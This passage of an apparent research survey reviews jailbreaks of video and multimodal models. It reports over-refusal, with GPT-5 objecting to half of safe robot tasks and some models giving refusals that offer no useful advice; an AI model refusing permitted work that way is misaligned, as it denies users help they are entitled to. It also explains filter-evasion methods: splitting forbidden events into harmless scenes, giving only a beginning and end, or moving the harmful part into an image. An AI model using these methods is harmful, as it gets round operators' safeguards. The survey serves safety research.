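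A simple control would help even with a model that accepts only text. The experimenter could replace the described sound with a phrase about something else, such as a facial expression, that is just as strongly associated with the event in written language. If the attack worked equally well, sound would have no special role in it.

A model that accepts recordings allows a more direct test. Keep the scene $n$ and the initial noise the same, and provide the sound either as words or as a recording. Each form needs a suggestive version $a$ and a neutral version $a'$, such as rain. The effect of the sound on the log odds of the event is

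$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p(h \mid n,a)}{1-p(h \mid n,a)} - \ln\frac{p(h \mid n,a')}{1-p(h \mid n,a')}$$

If $\Delta$ is positive for words but zero for recordings, the association depends on language. If it is positive for recordings as well, the model has probably learned what the sound itself co-occurs with. The recordings must not contain speech. If the model's audio encoder learned from captioned sounds, it may also place the recording of a scream close to the word "scream", so a positive $\Delta$ for recordings could still come from language.

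Training two small models would avoid that problem. Both would learn from the same clips and captions, but one would have the soundtracks shuffled among the clips. Shuffling would remove only the links between sound and picture, leaving those between words and pictures intact. Neither experiment needs harmful content, since either could test whether the sound of barking makes a dog appear.

### What happens between two harmless moments

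Video models usually generate all the frames of a clip together, so each frame has to fit the others. If a prompt describes a full glass at the edge of a table and then a wet floor covered in broken glass, the clip has to connect the two scenes. The obvious way is to show the glass falling, although the prompt never mentions a fall.

Let $b$ be the beginning, $e$ the end and $m$ the event in the middle. By Bayes' rule,

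$$p(m \mid b,e) = \frac{p(m \mid b)\,p(e \mid m,b)}{p(e \mid b)}$$

Suppose that 5 percent of clips that start with a glass at the edge of a table show it falling. Broken glass appears on the floor in 95 percent of the clips with a fall and 0.1 percent of those without one. If a clip starts with the glass at the edge and ends with broken glass on the floor, the probability of a fall is 98 percent. An attacker can use the same inference to get an event that the operator forbids, by describing only what comes before and after it. A filter that checks each moment separately detects nothing forbidden, and one that reads the whole prompt has to infer the missing event.

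In *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) divided unsafe stories into sequences of milder scenes. They tested 220 requests from T2VSafetyBench on five commercial models, with GPT-4o as the judge. For comparison, they adapted RPG-RT, an attack on image generators, and gave each attack up to 15 attempts per request.

| Model | Plain request | RPG-RT | Scene splitting |
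|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | 52.3% | 77.2% |
| Hailuo T2V-01 | 40.9% | 55.9% | 84.1% |
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 61.8% | 78.2% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | 57.7% | 78.6% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | 34.1% | 68.6% |

These rates are higher than SPARK's, but they exclude three categories, including public figures and copyright. Excluding the same categories would raise SPARK's average on Hailuo from 60 to 67 percent. SPARK was also tested on a newer version of Hailuo.

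The effect of splitting is clearer with a single attempt per request. On Hailuo, success rose from 40.9 percent for plain requests to 53.6 percent with splitting alone and 56.4 percent with both splitting and milder wording. Milder wording alone raised it only to 42.7 percent. The pattern on Veo 2 was similar, but the increase from splitting alone, from 33.1 to 37.7 percent, could be due to chance with 220 requests. So the arrangement in time seems to matter more than the wording.

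The rest of the gain came mostly from feedback between attempts. On Veo 2, one attempt succeeded 42.7 percent of the time, and up to five fresh attempts raised this only to 46.4 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 94 percent. When Lee and colleagues used the result of each attempt to revise the next, five attempts reached 60.9 percent. SPARK's six clips per request probably also helped mainly by providing feedback, and plain requests might not have gained much from five more tries.

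The team also scored the prompts from Veo 2 with OpenAI's moderation tool. For violence, the average score was 0.35 for the original requests, 0.22 for the complete split prompts and 0.04 for their individual scenes. For pornography, the three scores were 0.79, 0.52 and 0.25. Scoring all the scenes together recovers part of what the splitting hides. The single-scene averages may also make the attack look harder to detect than it is, because a filter that checks scenes separately would need only one explicit scene among four mild ones to flag the prompt.

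#### Only a beginning and an end

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), who include several of SPARK's authors, went further in *Two Frames Matter* by specifying only the first and last moments of a clip, in less explicit wording. They again used 700 requests, 50 in each of the 14 categories, and the same four commercial models. The average success rate was 52 percent on Pixverse, 60 percent on Hailuo, 49 percent on Kling and 45 percent on Seedance.

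They report an advantage of up to 12 points over SPARK, but they compared their attack with SPARK's first version, called VEIL. The revised SPARK results, from the same month, equal theirs on Pixverse and Hailuo and are better on Kling and Seedance. SPARK also does better on three of the four models in the category for harmful sequences of actions, where an attack that relies on time should have its greatest advantage.

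When Chen and colleagues added a description of the middle, average success fell from about 52 to 31.5 percent. This would be expected if the model fills the gap with the harmful event by itself and a description constrains it. But the extra text also gave the safeguards more to react to, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

When the team kept the less explicit wording but removed the format with a beginning and an end, success fell to 15 percent. For sequences of actions, it fell from 63 to 21 percent. The team takes this as evidence that the format matters most. However, 15 percent is about half the rate for plain requests, whereas milder wording made almost no difference in the scene-splitting tests. The rewording may have removed much of the content along with the explicit terms, so the comparison probably exaggerates the contribution of time.

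Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, used a harmless "before" and "after" in a similar way on Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling 1.0. Their attack's success rate was on average 18.6 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest earlier attack. A gain of that size would raise a 50 percent success rate to about 59 percent.

They point out that video filters typically check only a sample of frames. The judges in the experiments also sampled frames. SPARK's judge looked at one frame per second, which gives an event lasting 0.4 seconds only a 40 percent chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Chen and colleagues' judge looked at two frames per second. Both studies may therefore have missed short events that an ordinary viewer would notice.

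#### A picture as the beginning

Users can often supply the first frame themselves. In an example from *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user provides a picture of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of the two people hugging. Neither input is objectionable, but the result is a fake video of politicians. The benchmark has 392 pairs of images and texts, but not all of them combine harmless inputs, because some of the texts explicitly describe a violent act.

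GPT-4o rated how unsafe the resulting videos were, from 0 to 100. The average ratings ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. Those two models also had the lowest and highest scores for video quality, 46.9 and 66.8. Gen-3 Turbo rejected some requests, but it also struggled with a harmless request for a dancing person, so it seems safer partly because it is worse at generating videos.

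Indirect prompts also work less well on weaker models. *VMDT* (2025) found that rephrased requests produced less harmful video than plain ones, and attributed this to the models' limited capability. In Ma and colleagues' tests, translating the self-harm prompts into Chinese reduced CogVideoX's score from 70.8 to 32.0. Better models will presumably understand such prompts, so this protection is unlikely to last.

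### The same attacks on one model

*TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks on the same 70 requests in six categories, using CogVideoX-5B with the same text filter, based on GPT-4o mini. An attack succeeded if at least one of its first five or ten prompts produced the intended harmful content.

| Attack | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 55.4% | 72.9% |
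| Between Safe Boundaries | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| Two Frames Matter | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| SPARK | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Scene splitting | 18.3% | 35.7% |

SPARK's own tests on CogVideoX had the opposite order, with SPARK succeeding 50 percent of the time and DACA 35 percent. The added filter explains some of SPARK's lower rate. Fang and colleagues also fixed each attack's sequence of prompts in advance, which removes the feedback that SPARK and scene splitting rely on. Their clips had only 17 frames and lasted about two seconds, leaving little time for a story to develop. They were also presenting a rival attack, and one of them is a co-author of *Between Safe Boundaries*. These results show how strongly such figures depend on the set-up, but not that SPARK's original figures were wrong.

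The study is more informative about where the attacks failed. Chen and colleagues write the probability of success as the chance of passing the prompt filter times the chance of passing the output filter. That leaves out a step, because the model also has to produce the harmful content:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{video passes} \mid \text{harm})$$

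The middle factor was the bottleneck. The text filter didn't block any of the two-frame attack's prompts, yet 84.0 percent of the attempts produced none of the intended harmful content. The share of attempts that passed the filter but then failed in this way was 88.5 percent for SPARK and 83.7 percent for scene splitting. Harmless cues passed the filter easily, but on this model they were usually too weak to produce the event.

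### Models that generate sound and picture together

Some models that generate video with sound also accept audio, images and video as input. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with 11,024 harmful requests that each combined at least two kinds of input. Three of the four, LTX-2, MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman, are open models, and the fourth, Seedance 2.0, is a commercial service with its own safeguards.

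The team first had three AI models judge the clips, but the models agreed unanimously on only 62 percent and missed harm that came from sound and picture together. Three human experts then rated all 32,592 clips and agreed unanimously on 96 percent. SPARK's judge was given only frames, so it could not have detected harm that depended partly on sound.

Some requests split an event into fragments that are harmless on their own and reveal the harm only when seen in order. The table compares them with requests whose harmful aim is explicit.

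| Generator | Open requests | Harmless fragments in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 96.2% | 88.0% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 88.5% | 70.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 31.2% | 42.1% |

Splitting the event made success less likely on the three open models and more likely on Seedance 2.0. SPARK's results were similar, with a large gain on commercial services and very little on open models. As with image generators, indirect requests help an attacker mainly when the service is filtered. If every request that wasn't refused produced one clip, the totals suggest that Seedance 2.0 refused about 4,300 requests, or 39 percent. Since 34 percent of its requests produced harmful clips, more than half of the clips it produced were harmful.

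The results for different inputs only partly support the idea that sound is a powerful cue, because audio did well with text but poorly without it. On Seedance 2.0, requests with text and audio succeeded 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.4 percent for text and a picture and 41.9 percent for text and a video. Text, audio and video together reached 65.9 percent. Without text, requests with audio succeeded 20.9 percent of the time with a picture and 15.0 percent with a video.

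The audio in this benchmark is also largely synthetic speech, which can carry a request in words. The higher rates with text and audio may therefore only mean that Seedance 2.0 checks spoken language less thoroughly than typed language. Of all the requests, 87 percent contained at least one input that was harmful by itself. Jiang and colleagues did find that harmless inputs can jointly lead to harmful clips, and 1,450 of their requests are of this kind. But testing whether the sound of a scream leads a model to draw violence would still require a recording without any words. LTX-2 would suit this experiment because it accepts audio and is open.

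## Multimodal language models that read images, sound and text together

Suppose a user photographs a traffic light and asks a multimodal language model, "Can I cross now?" The question and the photograph are both harmless, but "yes" is a dangerous answer if the light is red. A keyword filter reads only the question, so it treats a red light and a green one alike. An attacker can exploit this by putting the part that would trigger a refusal in the picture and keeping the text harmless.

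A picture can also affect the answer when it shouldn't. If a model has learned to associate red with danger, a red mark on a photograph may lead it to refuse a harmless request.

### Familiar combinations are easier to read

To measure how far LLaVA's accuracy depends on co-occurrence, Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a CLIP image encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. This let them calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI) from the encoder's training captions. For each question about an image, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words in the question and the correct answer.

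| Questions | Correlation between PMI and accuracy | Gap between top and bottom 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| About writing in pictures (TextVQA) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| General, open-ended (VQAv2) | 0.62 | 15 points |
| General, yes or no (VQAv2) | 0.80 | 4 points |

The pattern also appeared with OpenAI's version of CLIP, whose training data isn't public. With the same PMI values from LAION-400M, the gap was 10 points on TextVQA and 13 on the open-ended questions. An attacker may therefore be able to estimate a closed model's associations from public captions. Replacing the smallest of four image encoders with the largest narrowed the gaps by less than two points.

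Qu and Xie trace the effect to the image encoder, but the language model may also contribute. They include the correct answer when they calculate PMI, and a language model can often guess a typical answer without using the image. For a question about the colour of a banana, "yellow" has a high PMI and is also the best guess. Asking the same questions with blank images would show how much of the gap comes from guessing.

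They also report that LLaVA leans towards "yes" when the concepts in a question often go together, whatever the picture shows. The rate of "yes" answers rose with the PMI of the question (r = 0.77), but they measured this only on questions whose correct answer is "yes", where the rate of "yes" answers is the same as accuracy. LLaVA may instead have recognised familiar combinations better. A lean towards "yes" would also make accuracy fall as PMI rises on questions whose correct answer is "no".

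### Objects that a scene leads a model to expect

A model biased towards answering "yes" would report objects that aren't there, an error known as object hallucination. Even a model that weighed its evidence perfectly would make some of these errors. The odds calculation for cues in a prompt also applies here. The rest of the scene sets the starting odds that an object is present, and what the model can make out at the object's possible location multiplies those odds.

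Suppose that 80 percent of dinner plates have a fork beside them, and that a blur next to one plate is three times as likely to appear when there is no fork as when there is one. The probability of a fork is still 57 percent, so a model that reports whatever is more likely than not will report a fork. Suppose also that 1 percent of bathrooms contain a fork. Even if a shape on a bathroom shelf is 20 times as likely to appear when there is a fork as when there isn't, the probability of a fork is only 17 percent, so the model won't report a fork even when one is there.

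Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem note in *SAVeS* (2026) that several studies attribute hallucinations partly to statistical biases of this kind. In *OODBench* (2026), Lin, Bai and colleagues measured something closer to the opposite error, missing an object in an unusual place. They collected about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on common objects that either have little to do with the main scene or look unusual. Ten models did notably worse on these than on typical objects.

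This fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of the scene. Lin and colleagues used CLIP-style contrastive models to select objects that scored unexpectedly low. Small or half-hidden objects could score low in any setting, and models with similar image encoders would then struggle with them too.

### Harmless pictures with harmless questions

Two benchmarks from 2024 test whether a model notices that a picture makes an ordinary request dangerous. One of them, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), has 269 cases in nine areas, including self-harm, crime and privacy. People wrote 167 of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the rest with human editing. All reviewers had to agree that neither the picture nor the text was significantly harmful on its own. The safety filters for GPT-4V and Gemini agreed with the reviewers about 95 percent of the time. These filters do more than match words, so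 replacing a keyword filter with a trained one isn't enough if the trained filter misses what the picture and text mean together.

Human judges then rated the answers of 15 models to the 167 human-written cases. GPT-4V did best, with 53.3 percent safe answers, and 13 of the 15 models stayed below 50 percent. GPT-4V's safe answers were often refusals that offered no useful advice. These count as safe, but they are poor answers for a user who may be thinking about suicide.

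*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) paired each request with a safe and an unsafe scene. Asking how to practise running, for example, is harmless on a walkway but dangerous at the edge of a cliff. The paper's benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,960 pairs of requests and pictures, 1,200 for a chat assistant and 760 for a household robot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, at 64.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the chat scenes, it responded appropriately to 94.8 percent of the safe situations but only 43.5 percent of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o responded appropriately to 19.8 percent of the unsafe situations, and LLaVA 1.6 to 1.7 percent. These models mostly answered the question and ignored what the picture implied.

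#### Shortcuts

A high score on a multimodal safety benchmark doesn't prove that a model combined the picture with the text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that were not given the request still ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 88 to 90 percent of the time on MSSBench and one other benchmark. In pairs that shared a picture, a classifier given the request with a grey canvas in place of the picture reached 96 percent, so the wording of the requests was enough to predict the label.

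The way Zhou and colleagues collected their chat scenes may explain part of this. The safe photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from a web search, so the two groups may differ in style as well as in how dangerous the scenes are. The low scores from 2024 are still informative, because the models failed even though any difference in style would have made the right answer easier to find.

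#### Models of 2025 and 2026

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers to 89 of the 167 human-written cases from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, or 53.3 percent. GPT-4V got the same score two years earlier, though with human judges instead of an automatic one. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 45.5 percent, and Gemma 3 scored between 31 and 40 percent, depending on its size.

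Hinojosa and colleagues tested commercial models on 67 robot tasks from MSSBench and 60 of their own, each with a safe and an unsafe picture. They prompted the models to check for risks before planning each task. The table shows how often the models refused or warned of a risk.

| Model | MSSBench, unsafe | MSSBench, safe | New tasks, unsafe | New tasks, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 10.4% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
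| GPT-5-mini | 49.3% | 23.9% | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 20.9% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% | 14.9% | 98.3% | 56.7% |

GPT-5 handled nearly all of the unsafe new tasks correctly, but it also objected to half of the safe ones. Averaged over safe and unsafe pictures, it responded correctly 72 percent of the time on MSSBench and 74 percent on the new tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 and 71 percent. Most of the difference between the two sets of tasks therefore comes from how cautious the models were. GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

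*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, shows a similar weakness. It contains 8,187 combinations of real photographs and text. People rated the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models labelled the combination correctly about 90 percent of the time when all three ratings were "unsafe", but between 20 and 55 percent of the time when only the combination was unsafe.

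With borderline cases counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best F1 score among the models, at 74.6 percent. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. Human raters reached 91 percent, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the team compared each rater with a majority vote that included the rater's own answer.

### Moving the harmful part out of the text

In TwoHamsters, uploaded pictures supplied the parts of a new harmful picture. In attacks on multimodal language models, the picture supplies the missing part of a request, and the harm is in the model's answer. Hinojosa and colleagues point to earlier attacks that used an image to build the context for a harmful answer.

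Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3 percent of requests when the harmful part was in the text, but to only 53.3 percent when the harm depended on the picture. They also used HoliSafe, a benchmark that covers every combination of harmless and harmful inputs. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Both inputs harmless | Only the picture harmful | Only the text harmful | Both harmful |
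|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7% | 92.5% | 33.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.2% | 96.7% | 52.2% | 41.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.5% | 92.2% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1% | 99.8% | 79.6% | 75.7% |

All four models were safest when the text itself was harmful. The combinations contain different requests, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the same request were moved from the text to the picture. But the gaps are very large and appear in every model.

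*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in JanusFlow, a model that both reads and generates images. Its safety score was 0.505 when the picture and text were both harmful, but 0.193 when only the picture was. These models seem to have learned to associate refusal with harmful words more than with harmful situations. If so, their refusals share some of the weakness of a keyword filter. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* gives a plausible reason, that open models often get safety training only for their language component.

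Xiao and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes. In the layers that govern refusal, harmful words received 16.2 percent of the attention to text, while harmful parts of the picture received 3.0 percent of the attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare because a picture usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each token gets a smaller share. A better comparison would divide each share by the number of harmful tokens that received it.

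Stronger models may not share this weakness to the same degree. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, compares context given in pictures with the same context given in words. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that responded more cautiously to the pictures.

Sound can also make a harmless request unsafe. For example, a request for help lighting candles becomes dangerous if the recording contains the hiss of escaping gas. *MCBench* (2026) includes safe and unsafe versions of such situations, and the model has to combine an image, an audio clip and a written utterance to judge the request. Because the utterance is given as text, the clip can test the model's use of sounds without also carrying a spoken request.

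### Cues that change the answer but not the danger

None of these benchmarks alone shows whether a model fails because of a learned association or because it can't reason about the situation. An experiment can test for association by changing a detail that doesn't affect the danger. If the model's answer changes, it is responding to that detail.

Hinojosa and colleagues did this by drawing coloured circles on the MSSBench robot scenes. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, again counting refusals and warnings:

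| Circles | Instruction | Unsafe scenes | Safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Check for risks | 34.3% | 14.9% |
| Red | Focus on red circles | 73.1% | 38.8% |
| Red | Focus on circles | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| White | Focus on red circles | 26.9% | 10.4% |

In a separate comparison of colours, white circles led to refusals in 41.8 percent of the unsafe scenes, compared with 73.1 percent for red. Hinojosa and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to associate red with danger. The table suggests that the association depends on the prompt too. Red circles had a much smaller effect when the instruction didn't name the colour, and the word "red" had no such effect when the circles were white.

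The model refused far more often with red circles than with orange ones (73.1 against 47.8 percent), but not because it understood the scene better. It named the correct hazard in 28.4 percent of the unsafe scenes with both colours. If the extra refusals had come from the colour's name helping the model find the right part of the picture, it should also have identified the hazard more often.

The effect of colour varies widely between models. Red circles raised the refusal rate by 10 points over white ones in Qwen3-VL-32B and by 7 points in DeepSeek-VL. LLaVA-HF-13B refused almost everything with either colour. On the new tasks, however, DeepSeek-VL refused less often with red than with white.

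The team also built an automated attack that marks irrelevant objects in red and the relevant one in white. In tests on two Qwen models, it raised refusals in safe scenes from 15–22 percent to 81–97 percent. Such an attack could make a robot useless, but it doesn't get a model to give forbidden help, because refusals in unsafe scenes also rose. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B didn't name the real hazard in any of the unsafe MSSBench scenes.

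A sticker with the word "DANGER" had a similar effect, raising Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate in safe scenes from 23.3 to 91.7 percent. This is weaker evidence of a misplaced association, since a person might also hesitate at a danger sign. A "SAFE" sticker hardly changed the model's refusal rate in unsafe scenes, which fell from 86.7 to 85.0 percent.

The text-only counterpart is semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant detail in a prompt influences the answer. Suppose a user writes that a woman's favourite colour is green and asks what she might cook tonight. If a language model suggests pesto more often than it would for a woman who likes white, the colour has leaked into the answer. The same comparison tests a cue in an image prompt. A blocklist can't prevent leakage, because almost any word could cause it.

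### Hazards that models see but don't act on

An experiment that tests for a failure of reasoning has to change the danger and keep everything else the same. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red or a detergent pod on a child's saucer. Both pictures in a pair come with the same request, and neither picture nor request is harmful by itself. A separate question, such as whether the light is red, tests whether the model sees the change.

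Three open models classified an unsafe picture as safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they correctly answered the question about what had changed between the two pictures, so they had detected the hazard. Qwen2.5-VL-32B identified the difference in 51 of the 60 pairs but classified both pictures correctly in only 28.

The team then traced where the information gets lost by copying internal values from the model's processing of the safe picture into its processing of the unsafe one and checking where this changed the verdict. In successful cases, information about the hazard moves from the changed region of the picture to the text after it, and then to the last position in the input, which determines the answer. When a model detects a hazard but fails to classify the situation as dangerous, the information doesn't reach the text. The answer to the perception question depends on a different internal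 signal, which helps explain how a model can report a red light and still classify crossing as safe.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers by Qwen3-VL-8B and found a smaller but still large share of such failures. In 63 percent of the answers, the model responded to the risky element but raised no concern about it. The other 37 percent didn't reflect the element at all, though the model may have seen the risk in some of these too, since an answer need not mention everything in the picture.

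Robots also have difficulty knowing where to look. Zhou and colleagues split the MSSBench robot tasks into steps and replaced the model's work with the correct result, one step at a time. Claude's accuracy rose from 62.1 percent unaided to 76.3 percent when they told it which object or condition mattered, and to 83.6 percent when they also gave it a correct description of that object or condition. GPT-4o went from 69.0 to 82.2 and then 87.1 percent. The models thus made more errors in choosing what to check than in seeing it, and they still got 13 to 16 percent of cases wrong when given both pieces of information.

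Palaskar and colleagues found signs of both problems. In 34 percent of the errors on combinations, the model had rated the picture and the text correctly on their own and failed only at combining them. But models also tended to reject safe and borderline combinations that contained one unsafe element, such as a disturbing historical photograph with a question about its date, which looks more like an association between the element and refusal. One change to the wording of the instructions cut Gemini 1.5's refusal rate on borderline requests from 62.4 to 10.4 percent, but it also cut the rate on unsafe requests from 90.8 to 53.9 percent.

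Most of the missed dangers therefore look like failures to reason about the situation, while the coloured circles and many needless refusals suggest that models rely on learned associations. The two causes may still overlap. A detergent pod rarely appears on a saucer, and a model may judge the scene safe because nearly everything else found on saucers is harmless. If so, models in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' test should miss hazards most often when the hazard and its setting have a low PMI. Researchers could check this using the captions of LAION-400M.

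## What filtering or poisoning the training data does to associations

An obvious remedy for harmful associations is to remove unsafe pictures before training, whereas concept erasure changes a finished model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how far filtering helps by training the same image generator repeatedly on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures.

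### The same generator on seven training sets

The team started with 7.94 million pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2 percent) as unsafe. The team varied the unsafe share from 0 to 9.6 percent by removing these pictures or adding copies of them. Each trained model generated pictures for 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with the adversarial prompts spread evenly over nine categories such as violence and nudity. LlavaGuard also classified the generated pictures.

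| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Across the four large training sets, unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe data, though raising that share from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than a percentage point. Three other classifiers gave different levels of unsafe output (estimates for the fully filtered model ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent), but their estimates were also lowest at 0 percent unsafe data and higher at 1.2 and 5 percent.

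The share and the number of unsafe pictures rise together in these four sets, so the smaller sets are needed to tell which one matters. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 percent unsafe output when mixed into almost eight million pictures, but 26.2 percent when mixed into one million. With the share fixed at 1.2 percent, cutting the collection from eight million pictures to one million made no significant difference. The set of 100,000 led to more unsafe output despite having the fewest unsafe pictures, which the team attributes to its lack of variety.

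A third possibility is that unsafe output depends on how many times training presents an unsafe picture. Every model processed 25.6 million pictures, so pictures in smaller sets were repeated more often. Whatever the size of the set, training presented unsafe pictures about 310,000 times at a share of 1.2 percent and 2.5 million times at 9.6 percent. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the share, the team trained another model with a share of 0.6 percent for twice as long, which also gave about 310,000 presentations. Its unsafe output barely changed during the second half of training (18.4 to 18.8 percent) and stayed below the 20.0 percent of the 1.2 percent model on the same prompts. This favours the share as the explanation, but the evidence is limited to one model and a gap of 1.2 points.

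Training results also vary by chance. Five versions of the fully filtered model averaged 14.5 to 19.3 percent unsafe output, and five versions of the 1.2 percent model averaged 21.6 to 22.0 percent. The ranges don't overlap, so filtering seems to reduce unsafe output. But individual tests of the filtered versions ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent, so a difference of a few points between two single models means little. Some of these figures may also contain a copying error, because the first version's results with five different random seeds for drawing are identical to the five versions' results with the first seed.

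Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the total rise, compared with 2.4 for nudity and 2.1 for violence. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to filter nudity and violence carefully than to prioritize categories by size. Filtering didn't measurably reduce picture quality.

### What remains after filtering

The fully filtered model still produced 16.6 percent unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues tried several changes to see where this floor comes from.

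| Version of the fully filtered model | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.6% |
| Without any picture that one of four judges flagged | 13.6% |
| Trained on real photographs | 23.1% |
| With CLIP as text encoder | 14.7% |
| With SafeCLIP as text encoder | 9.6% |
| After fine-tuning on safe pictures only | 25.3% |

The stricter filter removed another 14.7 percent of the collection, but the 3-point drop is within the range of chance for single models. A second comparison, with 769,000 pictures in each set, found a difference in the same direction (13.8 against 15.3 percent), but any benefit is small.

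The 1.49 million real photographs had been filtered only by LlavaGuard. Dataset size can't explain their higher rate of unsafe output, because the synthetic set of 769,000 images produced much less. A model trained on photographs may draw more realistic pictures, which a judge would flag more readily.

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers retrained to weaken its links to unsafe content. The retraining accounts for about 5 of the 7 points of improvement, and the rest came from switching to CLIP. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data (13.0 percent) did better than the original encoder with filtered data. The team also tried to find and remove a single "unsafe" direction in the original encoder's vectors, but the rate didn't fall, so the problem doesn't seem to lie in one direction.

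Fine-tuning used about 3,000 attractive pictures that the four judges considered safe. It raised unsafe output by 8.7 points in the fully filtered model and by 5.8 points, to 32.2 percent, in the model with the highest unsafe share. Filtering still helped, but less than before. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more capable and realistic, and so better at drawing unsafe scenes. This would also help explain why unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year across 17 open models released since October 2022, regardless of what was done to their training data.

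They attribute the floor to the model composing unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model that can draw a person, a kitchen floor and a red liquid can combine them when a prompt describes a murder. No filter that examines training pictures one at a time can prevent this, because each part comes from an acceptable picture. As evidence, they note that most of the other judges flagged only 1.0 percent of the pictures LlavaGuard had passed, which seems far too few to explain a floor of 13 to 23 percent.

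Composition is plausible, but those two percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of all training pictures and the other comes from a test in which 90 percent of the prompts were adversarial. The team's statement that the model amplifies 1.2 percent of unsafe data 17-fold has the same problem. In one sample, 609 prompts led to unsafe pictures from the fully filtered model, and only three of those prompts were safe. The floor mainly shows that a filtered model can still carry out many unsafe requests, and it is weak evidence about harmless words.

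On the 1,000 safe prompts, the rate of unsafe output stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 percent for all seven training sets. The two models with a 9.6 percent share had the lowest and highest rates, so these differences are probably noise. The team thinks the remaining 1 percent may be classifier error.

The captions may partly explain why unsafe data had so little effect here. AI models had written or expanded most of them, and such captions tend to be detailed. If captions mention nudity whenever the picture contains it, the model learns to draw nudity on request and is unlikely to add it elsewhere. Ordinary web captions leave out more, so a model can more easily link their harmless words with things in the picture that they don't mention. The real photographs in this study also had machine-written captions, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary web captions would behave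 as well.

### Average use and deliberate search

A steady 1 percent seems hard to reconcile with *ART* and *Adversarial Nibbler*, which found many safe-looking prompts with unsafe results. But they looked for such prompts, while Friedrich and colleagues measured an average. Let $q(c)$ be the share of users' requests that consist of the prompt $c$. The average rate of harmful pictures is

$$\bar r = \sum_c q(c)\,p(h \mid c)$$

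A searcher looks for prompts with a high $p(h \mid c)$, and it doesn't matter to the searcher how seldom anyone else types them.

Suppose that 2 percent of harmless prompts produce a harmful picture half the time and the other 98 percent never do. The average rate is 1 percent, so testing 1,000 prompts yields about ten harmful pictures, and testing 12,000 yields about 120. If someone publishes the 120 successful prompts as a benchmark, other researchers who rerun them on the same model will measure an attack success rate of about 50 percent. This is consistent with the 1 percent average because the benchmark contains only prompts that have already produced a harmful picture.

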